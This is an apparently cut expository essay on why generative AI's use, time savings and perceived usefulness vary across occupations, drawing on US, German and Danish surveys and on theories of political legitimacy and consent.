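# Why AI's Perceived Usefulness Differs Between Occupations, and What That Means for Legitimacy

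## What is measured, and what legitimacy means

Generative AI (hereafter AI) is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Workers have adopted it unevenly, and those who use it disagree about how much it helps them. Economists study this unevenness because it matters for productivity and wages. It also matters for politics, because if people accept a technology when it helps them, one that helps only some occupations may win acceptance from only part of the public.

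AI use at work can differ greatly between occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pooled four rounds of a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, conducted from August 2025 to May 2026. It found that 87.3% of computer and information research scientists used AI at work, compared with 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks. An occupation needed only twenty respondents to be ranked, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the gap is large. The percentages also don't show how much AI could do in either job, whether it saves anyone time, or whether the people who use it think it is worth having, so each of these needs a separate measure.

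### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology at work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine can do each task, rather than the whole job. A task is one activity within the job, such as preparing a report. The usual list of tasks for the United States comes from O*NET, a free public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements. These link to about 2,000 "detailed work activities", which are worded more broadly so that the same activity can appear in many occupations.

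The 2024 profile of receptionists and information clerks on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, listed nineteen tasks. Many involve words and records, such as scheduling appointments, preparing memos and correspondence, and proofreading. Others, such as greeting visitors and walking them to the right office, sorting the mail, or looking after the plants in the lobby, need a person in the building.

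Bick and colleagues use the broader activities and call them "tasks", which keeps survey questions short and makes occupations comparable but groups different kinds of work together. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, give the example of "execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cashier cashing a cheque for a customer and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. They also question the method more fundamentally, because a job may depend on tacit skills that no list of tasks records, and some tasks cannot begin until others are finished. A receptionist who calms an anxious visitor while transferring a call is doing two listed tasks and probably also using a tacit skill that the list omits.

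### Five measures of one job

Exposure is a prediction of how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, built one of the most widely used versions. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. If ChatGPT alone could do so, the task counted as directly exposed. Tasks that would first need extra software built on top of the model went into a separate category, and the rest counted as unexposed. The researchers then gave each occupation three scores. The score α counts only the directly exposed tasks, β adds the software-dependent tasks at half weight, and ζ adds them at full weight.

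Suppose raters judged four of the receptionist's nineteen tasks directly exposed and another eight exposed given the right software. If all tasks had equal weight (the real calculation gives core tasks double weight), α would be 4/19, or about 0.21; β would be (4 + 8/2)/19, or 0.42; and ζ would be 12/19, or 0.63. The same job can therefore look lightly or heavily exposed, depending on what one assumes about software that may not exist yet.

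Exposure scores have other limits. They do not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, a question Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open. Their raters were the researchers themselves, annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The researchers concede that people who do the jobs would have judged better. The scores are also dated. Bick and colleagues still use the original scores but note that the same method gives notably different results with newer models.

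An adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation, or of those doing a given task, who actually use AI for it. Bick and colleagues ask respondents for their occupation, then show them the ten activities that O*NET rates most important for it. Respondents tick the activities that are part of their job, and those who use AI at work also mark the ones it regularly helps with. This gives a rate for each occupation and each task. An occupation's rate can be much higher than the rate for any one of its tasks, because workers in the same occupation may use AI for different tasks. Respondents can report only the use they are aware of. A receptionist whose email program finishes sentences for her may answer "no" in good faith, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound.

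In their model, a worker adopts AI for a task when the gain in productivity exceeds the cost to that worker of adopting it. A job can therefore be highly exposed and show little use. Receptionists are the extreme case. When Bick and colleagues used ζ scores to predict adoption, the statistical fit put receptionists at 54.0%, more than seven times the share who reported using AI. (The 54.0% is a predicted adoption rate, and should not be read as the job's exposure score.)

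Now suppose the receptionist does use AI, for letters and appointment reminders. Her time savings are the extra hours she would have needed without it, as a share of the hours she worked. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reproduces the survey question, which asks respondents to imagine they had no access to generative AI last week and estimate how many additional hours the same work would have taken. If she worked 40 hours and thinks she would have needed 41, her time savings are 2.5%. This figure is her estimate of a hypothetical week. It also differs from the time she spent using AI, since an hour with a chatbot may save ten minutes or three hours. An average across AI users will be higher than one across all workers, which counts everyone who does not use AI as zero.

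Output is what the worker or the firm produces, and a saved hour adds to it only if someone uses that hour for more work. The St. Louis Fed economists point out that workers whose employers do not know about the saved time may take it as leisure on the job, which makes them better off but leaves productivity unchanged. Front-desk work may have another limit, because writing letters faster does not increase the number of visitors to greet.

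Bick and colleagues tie several of these quantities together in one line. Across the economy,

percentage gain in output = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

where, for each task *t*, ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much more productive AI makes them at it. Take a task that makes up 5% of all work. If 40% of the people doing it use AI and become 25% more productive, it contributes 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25, or half of one percent. An exposure score is in effect a guess about gₜ, since halving the time a task takes means doubling productivity. A large gₜ contributes nothing while aₜ is zero. The formula is deliberately simple, and it assumes that people put the time they save back into work.

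Perceived usefulness, the last of the five, is a person's own report of how much AI helps them. The term comes from the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1985) proposed in an MIT doctoral dissertation to explain why people adopt some computer systems and ignore others. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) defined it as a person's belief that using a particular system would improve their performance at work, and found that it correlated more strongly with use than the belief that a system is easy to use.

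Davis's concept is a belief, so it can differ from the other four measures. Our receptionist may save an hour a week but feel no gain, because phone calls fill the hour before she notices it. Or she may save no time but still be grateful that AI drafts the replies to angry customers that she used to dread. Someone who has never tried AI can also hold a firm view of its usefulness, based on news reports or on watching a colleague.

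### Acceptance and rightfulness

The word "legitimacy" has a descriptive and a normative sense. A rule or power has descriptive legitimacy if people accept it as rightful, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance, whatever people think of it. The best-known account of descriptive legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises it, a regime is legitimate when those who live under it believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Skilful propaganda may lead people to accept a government that does not deserve their acceptance, and they may reject a court that does deserve it because the court protects a minority they hate.

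Opinion polls can provide evidence of descriptive legitimacy, but they cannot establish normative legitimacy. Some theorists don't separate the two so sharply. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, which is a different test from whether people believe it is legitimate. In his view, the public's beliefs matter because they supply the standards that power has to meet, and measuring approval does not settle whether power has met them.

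Several groups hold power over AI. Governments permit, fund or restrict the technology, companies decide what to build and release, and employers bring it into the workplace. A person can accept one group's power as rightful and reject another's.

People may approve of an authority because of its results or because of how it reaches decisions. The usual terms for these two grounds, output legitimacy and input legitimacy, come from *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998). Under output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, binding decisions are justified because they serve the common interest. Under input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, they are justified because they come from the preferences of the people they bind. One resident might approve of an AI law because hospital waiting times have fallen since it passed, while her neighbour might approve because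 the representatives he voted for campaigned on it and then passed it.

Scharpf's input is not quite the same as fair procedure. A regulator can hold open hearings and publish its reasons while carrying out a policy that voters did not ask for. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds the term "throughput" for qualities of the process itself, such as accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. People who approve of a decision because the procedure was fair may therefore be approving of who decided or of how they decided, and survey questions do not always distinguish the two.

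Output legitimacy requires more than personal satisfaction. Scharpf ties it to the common interest of the whole constituency, and includes protection for minorities and individuals against abuse by the majority and safeguards against office holders who serve their own clients. The hour the receptionist saves is a private benefit. A million such hours would count towards output legitimacy only if the policy behind them also served the people who saved no time.

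Consent can mean an opinion, as when someone tells a pollster that she favors the development of AI. It can also mean an act that gives another party a right they did not have before. Even if a patient thinks an operation is an excellent idea, the surgeon may not begin until the patient agrees to it. John Locke used the second meaning when he argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can be subjected to another's political power without their own consent. John Simmons, a contemporary philosopher in Locke's tradition, concludes that a state may be justified, in that having it is morally better than having none, and still lack legitimate authority over people who never actually consented to it. This distinction matters for any argument that bases legitimacy on benefits.

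Evidence of "public consent" to AI includes both opinions given in polls and acts with legal effect, such as votes, permits and laws. Locke argued that consent can also be tacit, and philosophers still dispute whether living in a country is enough to give it. Using a chatbot at work seems to be even weaker evidence of consent, especially when the employer requires it.

### From benefit to legitimacy

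The idea that AI will gain legitimacy by being useful depends on five steps, each of which can fail. A person receives a benefit, notices it, credits AI with it, and supports the development of AI as a result. That support then helps make the governance of AI legitimate.

A person may get no benefit from AI, either because they do not use it or because the gain goes to somebody else. If the receptionist's employer responds to faster paperwork by cutting her paid hours, the employer gets the gain. A benefit that does arrive may go unnoticed. A patient who waits ten minutes has no way of knowing that the wait would otherwise have been twenty. People also credit benefits to the wrong source. The receptionist may attribute an easier week to her own growing skill, or to new scheduling software that she does not know contains AI. A benefit counts as visible here only when the person who receives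 it notices it and credits it to its source.

People who see a benefit from AI may still not support it. Someone can think AI is good for her but bad for society, for example if she values the tool but fears for her daughter's job prospects. People can also support AI without expecting to benefit themselves, out of national pride or hope for medical progress. High support is therefore poor evidence that the earlier links held.

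Support for AI does not automatically amount to legitimacy, even in the descriptive sense, because people can like a technology without accepting that a particular company or ministry has the right to decide about it. Support is even weaker evidence of legitimacy in the normative sense, because a majority pleased with AI could back rules that nobody had the authority to impose, or rules that place the burdens on the occupations that gain least.

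## How much AI use and time savings differ between occupations

The most detailed American figures on AI use at work come from Bick and colleagues, who use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 adults each quarter. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45% of workers answered yes.

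The respondents come from a commercial panel of people paid to take surveys, not a random sample of the country. Bick and colleagues correct for this with quotas and weights. On earnings and working from home, which the quotas did not target, their results are close to those of government surveys. Their figures for ChatGPT use also agree with a survey that sampled addresses at random, so the panel members do not seem unusually likely to use AI.

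### Rankings of occupations and tasks

Bick and colleagues pooled four quarters of data covering nearly 14,000 workers, enough to rank individual occupations by their rates of AI use. Six of the top ten are computing jobs, including information security analysts (85.4%) and computer programmers (81.2%). The other four are public relations specialists, personal financial advisers, chief executives and market research analysts, all above 78%. Animal caretakers come last at 5.3%, just below receptionists. Painters and licensed practical nurses are both at 10.4%, and fast-food workers and housekeeping cleaners are both at 11.3%. Most of the low-ranking jobs consist of physical work or personal care. Receptionists are an exception, because much of their work involves words and records.

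The task rankings follow a similar pattern. Of the workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61.3% use AI for it. The rate is 60.7% for preparing research reports and 57.5% for analyzing data to find trends. Ten tasks have a rate of zero, including driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients and, more surprisingly, recording service or repair activities, which is paperwork.

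A task may show no AI use partly by chance, because Bick and colleagues rank any task that at least twenty respondents perform. If one worker in ten used AI for a task, a sample of twenty would miss all of them about one time in eight. Small samples may also explain some unexpectedly high rates, such as 60.7% for construction equipment operators and 55.9% for shuttle drivers. With only twenty respondents, the margin of error on such a figure would be more than twenty percentage points either way. The overall order of occupations is more reliable, since their rates in November 2025 correlate at about 0.8 with their rates in each of the other three quarters.

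Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow" because more than 80% of workers are in occupations with an adoption rate above 20%, but only about one in six is in an occupation with a rate above 70%. The pattern is even clearer for individual tasks. About two in five tasks have an adoption rate above 20%, fewer than 3% have a rate above 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

An occupation can have a high rate of AI use even if no single task is done with AI by nearly everyone. Respondents ticked 4.7 tasks on average. If a job had five tasks, 30% of workers used AI for each, and those choices were independent, 83% would use it for at least one. Real choices are not independent, since some people use AI for everything and others for nothing, so the 83% is only an illustration.

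Adoption also varies a great deal within occupations. In about 40% of occupations, between 20% and 50% of workers use AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it. People with the same job title can therefore disagree widely about AI, even though the adoption rates of computer scientists and animal caretakers differ by eighty points.

### Hours saved

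In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and Deming use the same survey to estimate time savings each quarter for broad occupational groups. Workers who used AI for their job in the previous week answer the question about additional hours by choosing a bracket, from less than one hour to more than four. All other workers are counted as saving no time. Across all employed adults, time savings rose from 1.4% of work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

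Estimates for a single quarter are too noisy to compare. Among building cleaning and maintenance workers, for example, the reported time saving rose from 0.6% to 2.0% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and no obvious change in the job would explain a tripling in three months. Averaging the first three quarters of the record and the last three gives more stable estimates.

| Occupational group | Hours saved, late 2024 to mid-2025 | Hours saved, late 2025 to mid-2026 |
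|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Management | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Business and financial operations | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Education and library | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Community and social service | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Production | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Healthcare support | 0.9% | 1.2% |
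| Building cleaning and maintenance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Food preparation and serving | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| All employed adults | 1.6% | 2.1% |

In the later period, computer and mathematical workers saved about 103 minutes per 40-hour week, and production workers saved about 40. The gap has widened since late 2024, from about 38 minutes to just over an hour, because computer workers' savings grew while production workers' stayed flat. Managers and business and finance staff also widened their lead over production workers.

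Office and administrative staff, the group that includes receptionists, have nearly doubled their time savings and caught up with production workers. Computer workers used to save 3.6 times as much time as office staff and now save 2.6 times as much, but the gap in hours has grown slightly. The apparent progress of cleaning and maintenance workers comes entirely from the one odd quarter. The published series have no margins of error, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

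These averages depend on both how many people use AI and how much time each user saves. A group in which 80% use AI and save 5% of their hours averages 4%, while a group in which 20% use it and save 8% averages 1.6%, even though its users save more. The low average for production workers therefore does not show that those who use AI find it useless. However, the St. Louis Fed economists found that time savings and usage rise closely together across occupations.

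The same economists calculated that users saved 5.4% of their hours in November 2024, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Dividing the average saving across all workers, 2.2% of hours, by that share gives about 5.5% per user. This rough calculation suggests that the average has risen mainly because more people use AI, while the typical user saves about as much as before. Workers used AI in 6.3% of all work hours that quarter, so their reported savings come to roughly twenty minutes per hour of AI use.

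The top bracket is four hours or more, so a worker who saved five hours and one who saved fifteen give the same answer. In November 2024, a third of people who used AI every day reported saving that much, compared with 11.5% of those who used it on one day of the week.

### What users in different jobs report

The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees between 4 and 19 February 2026 and included a question on how AI had affected their productivity. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 21% of leaders who use AI at least a few times a year called the effect extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. Users in service jobs and in office and administrative support were more likely than others to report little effect, no effect or a negative one. This comparison between types of job covers only people who use AI, so a receptionist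 who starts using it may still gain less than her manager.

Kemp lists healthcare workers among the users who report the strongest productivity gains, yet healthcare practitioners save only 1.7% of their hours in the Fed series. One likely reason is that the Fed average includes non-users. If few nurses use AI, the average can be low even if those few find it very helpful.

Gallup's later findings help explain why some jobs benefit more. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), regular users say they now spend less of their day searching and drafting, but most notice no difference in how much they work with colleagues or how hard they have to think. An analyst who searches and writes all day has more time to save than a waiter. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) adds that AI users are more likely to hold quality jobs, so the reported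 gains in speed and creativity go disproportionately to people who were already better placed.

In its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey of March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI for any of eleven job tasks, and 55% said they had. It also asked those who had used AI in the previous week how much time it had saved them. The bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that a quarter had saved less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and another 15% more than four. One in ten had saved no time, and 3% said AI had made their work take longer.

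AI use differed widely by education. Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, 46% had used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16% of those with no more than a high school diploma. The gap was smaller among people who already used AI at work. Of these users, 75% of the graduates and 59% of the least educated group had used it in the previous week. Men and women differed mainly in how often they used AI. Among users, 30% of men and 17% of women used it every day. None of these comparisons controls for occupation, and graduates more often have desk jobs, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between occupations.

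The research group Epoch AI asked about tasks instead of whole jobs. With the pollster Ipsos, it surveyed 1,106 employed adults from 10 to 19 July 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. Its report, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), covers ten common office and professional tasks. Among workers who perform each task, the share using AI ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. Bick and colleagues found a similar share, 52%, for a nearly identical software task, even though the two surveys had very different samples.

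AI rarely did a whole task. Respondents said the task took less time in 37% of cases where AI did part of the work, and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, possibly because people did more of the task or did it better. One in five workers also said AI now handles something they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI put this question to the people who delegate, so the result doesn't show how the coworkers view the change.

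### Why surveys disagree on the share of users

Published estimates of the share of Americans using AI at work vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025 whose estimates range from 18% to 78%. Much of the difference arises because the surveys asked different questions.

| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
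|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Workers who have used AI for any of eleven tasks | 55% |
| Kemp | February 2026 | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| The FRED Blog | Second quarter of 2026 | Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 39% |
| Kemp | February 2026 | Employees who use AI a few times a week or more | 28% |
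| Allen | November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| Allen | December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the period that the question covers. Of the 55% in the Census survey, 70% had used AI in the previous week. That is about 38% of all workers, close to the 39% in the FRED series. Of the same 55%, 24% had used it every day, or about 13% of all workers, which matches Gallup's figure for daily use. The period also matters in a Korean survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), where 51.8% had ever used generative AI for work but only 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Some disagreement remains, since a two-year study by Gallup and two partner organizations, described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), found that 28% of employees reported using AI at least weekly, well below the 39% in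 the FRED series.

Surveys of firms can show a much lower rate of AI use than surveys of workers because they count the share of firms that use AI, regardless of size. Imagine ninety-nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 990. If only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but half of all workers have an employer that does. If a third of the large firm's staff use it themselves, about 17% of all workers are users. American employment is also concentrated in larger firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only about 27% of workers, and Allen names this as the most important source of disagreement.

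The wording of a survey question can change the apparent gap in AI use between industries as well as the overall level. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked in its business survey whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", and St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes a rise in reported adoption to the change. Based on Allen's figures, the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms therefore went from being nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the factory floor.

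Surveys also define AI differently. The Census survey of households gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, a much broader category than generative AI. A broad definition may still produce a low count, because workers may overlook AI built into specialized software, as the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out. People may also understate or overstate their use. Allen suggests that employees and firms may once have been reluctant to admit using AI, whereas senior executives may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency.

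These problems affect estimates of overall adoption more than the ranking of occupations. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys and found that estimates of the share of workers using AI ranged from 20% to 40%, but programmers and a few similar occupations already had much higher adoption.

### Why chat logs give a different picture

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have also studied people's conversations with the companies' chatbots. They sorted samples of these conversations into O*NET tasks and calculated each task's share of the total. Chat logs do not depend on anyone's memory and can include tasks that a survey never listed. But they exclude people who do not use AI, so they cannot be used to calculate an adoption rate.

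Bick and colleagues express the problem in a formula:

share of chats for task *t* = (ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ) / C

Here ωₜ is again the task's share of all work and aₜ its adoption rate, while nₜ is the number of chats it takes to get help with the task once and C is the total number of chats. Suppose one task makes up 10% of all work and 20% of the people doing it use AI, while another makes up 2% of work and 60% use AI. If both need the same number of chats, the log will contain five chats about the first task for every three about the second, even though a worker doing the second is three times as likely to use AI. Tasks that take a long back-and-forth will make up a larger share of a log that counts every message separately, as OpenAI's does.

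The logs also rarely show the user's occupation, which makes it hard to match a chat to the right task. If an economics professor asks for help with the data for a paper, the matching O*NET activity is researching topics in her area of expertise. Software that has access only to the conversation will probably classify it as analyzing data, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of the OpenAI chats, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Many more people edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of preparing a report or drafting a contract.

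Bick and colleagues compared task shares in their own survey with those in logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, and the survey's correlation with the OpenAI and Microsoft logs was only about 0.1. The largest task is designing computer systems in Anthropic's data and gathering information in Microsoft's, perhaps because people choose different chatbots for different work.

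A few tasks cause most of the mismatch. One task accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each company's log. Correlations between task rankings are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 for the survey against the logs, so the sources match better on which tasks are common than on how common they are. Grouping the 332 tasks into nine broad categories raises the survey's correlation with the OpenAI and Anthropic data to nearly 0.6, but leaves it at 0.2 with Microsoft's.

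These errors affect comparisons between occupations because several researchers have used chat logs to estimate how much people in each occupation use AI. If the software files a lawyer's editing under a task that O*NET lists only for editors, the lawyer's use of AI counts towards the wrong occupation. Bick and colleagues think chat logs are better suited to measuring basic activities such as writing, which was the most common use both in OpenAI's logs and in earlier rounds of their own survey.

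## Why some jobs and workers gain more than others

Bick and colleagues calculate the gain for the whole economy by multiplying each task's share of work by its adoption rate and its productivity gain, then adding up the results. The same formula works for a single occupation. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a task adds little to the total gain if any one of them is low.

The table applies the formula to three invented jobs in which AI makes people 30% more productive at the tasks it suits and has no effect on the rest. This gain is optimistic but realistic. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports typical gains of 15–30% in field experiments and 20–60% in controlled trials.

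| Invented job | Share of work in suitable tasks | Adoption rate for those tasks | Gain when used | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60% | 60% | 30% | 10.8% |
| Clerk | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Care worker | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |

On average, analysts gain eighteen times as much from AI as care workers do, even though AI is equally good at the suitable tasks in both jobs. Analysts have six times as much suitable work and are three times as likely to use AI for it. The averages include people who don't use AI, whose gain is counted as zero. An analyst who used AI for every suitable task would gain 18%, while a care worker who did the same would gain only 3% and could fairly say that AI makes little difference.

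If clerks used AI as often as analysts do, their gain would triple to 9%. Care workers' gain would also triple, but only to 1.8%. Training and permission to use AI can therefore raise clerks' gain substantially but care workers' gain only slightly, because the nature of care work is the main limit on what care workers gain.

### When a worker adopts AI

A worker adopts AI for a task only when the gain outweighs the cost, and Bick and colleagues split that cost into three parts. For worker *i* and task *t*, it is

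χᵢₜ = μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

The first part, μₜ, is the same for everyone who does the task and is high if, for example, the task involves confidential data. The second part, ξᵢ, reflects the worker's skills, beliefs, preferences and past experience with AI. The last part, εᵢₜ, is specific to the combination of worker and task. For example, one person may find AI easier to use for coding than for brainstorming, while another may find the opposite.

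Suppose AI would make a medical secretary 30% more productive at writing letters, but protecting patients' data would take effort equivalent to a 20% loss in productivity, and learning to use a chatbot would add another 15%. The combined 35% loss is more than the gain, so she carries on without AI. A colleague who already uses a chatbot at home loses only 5% to learning, for a total of 25%, so she adopts it. Although the two women do the same work, they correctly reach different conclusions about whether AI is worth using.

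Bick and colleagues observe who uses AI and who doesn't, and suggest barriers that would explain the pattern. They do not observe the barriers themselves, so evidence about particular ones has to come from surveying workers directly.

### Which tasks suit AI

Generative AI works best when a worker can give it everything it needs on a screen and can check the result faster than she could have produced it. An analyst can upload a spreadsheet, ask for a chart and quickly see whether the totals are right. A care worker can ask for a draft of her shift notes, but a chatbot cannot help a patient out of bed, and an experienced care worker does not need instructions for doing so.

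Some desk work is also a poor fit for AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rate tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks, and how much context they need. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. More than 70% of the experiments in the review tested AI on simple, well-defined tasks, so the large gains reported in the literature may not carry over to work such as settling a dispute between two departments.

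In safety-critical work, AI may produce an answer quickly, but a person is still responsible for it. A doctor who checks every line of a prescription suggested by AI may lose most of the time it saved her. Bick and colleagues used exposure scores to predict how many people would use AI for each task, and some of the largest shortfalls in actual use were in medicine. They predicted that 25.5% of workers who prescribe treatments or devices would use AI to do so, but only 4.9% did. For evaluating patients' or clients' conditions, they predicted 17.9%, but the actual rate was 4.2%.

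Liability does not always keep people from using AI. Half of those who research laws and precedents use it for that task, far more than the predicted 27.8%, even though a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can get into serious trouble. One possible reason is that a lawyer can look up a precedent before relying on it, whereas a doctor may not find out that a diagnosis was wrong until the patient gets worse.

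### Why exposed jobs may show little use

Bick and colleagues tested how well six exposure scores predict actual AI adoption. Five account for between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations. The sixth, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues built in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, accounts for less than 1%. The best predictor, by Felten and colleagues, compares the abilities a job requires with those AI has demonstrated. Eloundou and colleagues' α score, which counts tasks the original chatbot could speed up on its own, accounts for 5%. Their ζ score also counts tasks that need extra software, and it accounts for 50%. This may be because people now use AI for many tasks that the chatbot alone could not have sped up.

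Scores are much worse at predicting an individual worker's AI use. ζ explains about 8% of the variation in AI use between workers. *Who Adopts AI?*, a study of firms and workers, found that the common exposure measures differ substantially in how well they predict adoption.

Based on the model, the poor fit may have several causes. Exposure scores leave out the cost of adopting AI, and their estimate of the gain may be wrong or too crude. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI at least halves the time it takes, so a task that takes 40% less time counts as unexposed, even though many people would be glad of the help.

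Clerical jobs show the largest gaps between prediction and use. Receptionists head the list, but they have company:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
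| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |

Bick and colleagues think that two kinds of barriers limit clerical workers' use of AI. Clerical tasks often follow a fixed procedure and involve confidential records, which raises μₜ. The workers may also have weaker computer skills or little incentive to try AI, which raises ξᵢ. For example, a bank teller has little reason to finish faster if she can't leave early, and she would risk her job by pasting a customer's account details into a chatbot.

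Bick and colleagues suggest that chief executives and special education teachers use AI more than predicted because they have more control over how they work. That explanation is less plausible for laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose adoption rate of 49.0% is also far above the predicted 20.6%. Small samples may better explain that gap.

Wages may matter too. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, argue that adoption depends on whether AI is profitable compared with the particular worker who would otherwise do the task. For example, if AI saves half an hour on a letter but costs €10 to set up and check, the time saved is worth €45 for a lawyer paid €90 an hour and €9 for a clerk paid €18 an hour. Only the lawyer has a financial reason to use AI, even though it writes the letter equally well for both.

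Lindenlaub and colleagues tested this idea using a representative survey of German employees. They estimated how productive workers are relative to their pay, converted exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity, and inferred the cost of using AI for each task from observed adoption. The resulting index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The index and the exposure scores give substantially different predictions for about 30% of workers. Some of the improvement is built in, because the index uses adoption data to estimate the costs that help explain adoption. Predicting adoption in another country or a later year would be a harder test.

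### What workers say stops them

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024 for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024). The workers came from eleven occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of each person's job, education and earnings. About a year after ChatGPT's launch, 41% had used it for work.

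Most of these workers already thought ChatGPT was useful. On average, they estimated that it could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks. But only about 23% of workers who believed this about a task planned to use ChatGPT for it in the next two weeks. Among people who had never used it, the figure was 3.3%. Davis found in 1989 that people who believe a system is useful tend to use it more, but among these workers the correlation between estimated time savings and past use was only 0.19.

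Humlum and Vestergaard asked people why they did not plan to use a tool they thought could halve their working time. The most common reasons were a need for training (42%) and employer restrictions (36%). Fewer than 9% said they were afraid of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology.

The barriers differed by occupation. Of the financial advisers who expected large time savings, 82% reported some barrier, compared with 35% of software developers. Employer restrictions were more common in jobs involving sensitive information, such as finance and law. Teachers more often said they needed training, and customer service workers worried about being replaced. Some teachers and journalists avoided ChatGPT because it made their work less enjoyable, a drawback that no exposure score includes.

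In an experiment, the researchers also showed a randomly chosen group of workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on their own tasks. These workers changed their beliefs and still held the new ones two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. Telling people that AI is useful can evidently raise its perceived usefulness without increasing its use.

These results date from ChatGPT's first year or so, and some of the barriers may have fallen since. Financial advisers had the lowest adoption rate of the eleven Danish occupations, at 12%. In the American survey of 2025 and 2026, personal financial advisers were in the top ten, at almost 80%. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, but a gap this large suggests that confidentiality is not a permanent obstacle. Employers can buy tools that keep client data private, or change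 their rules.

### Why people in the same job differ

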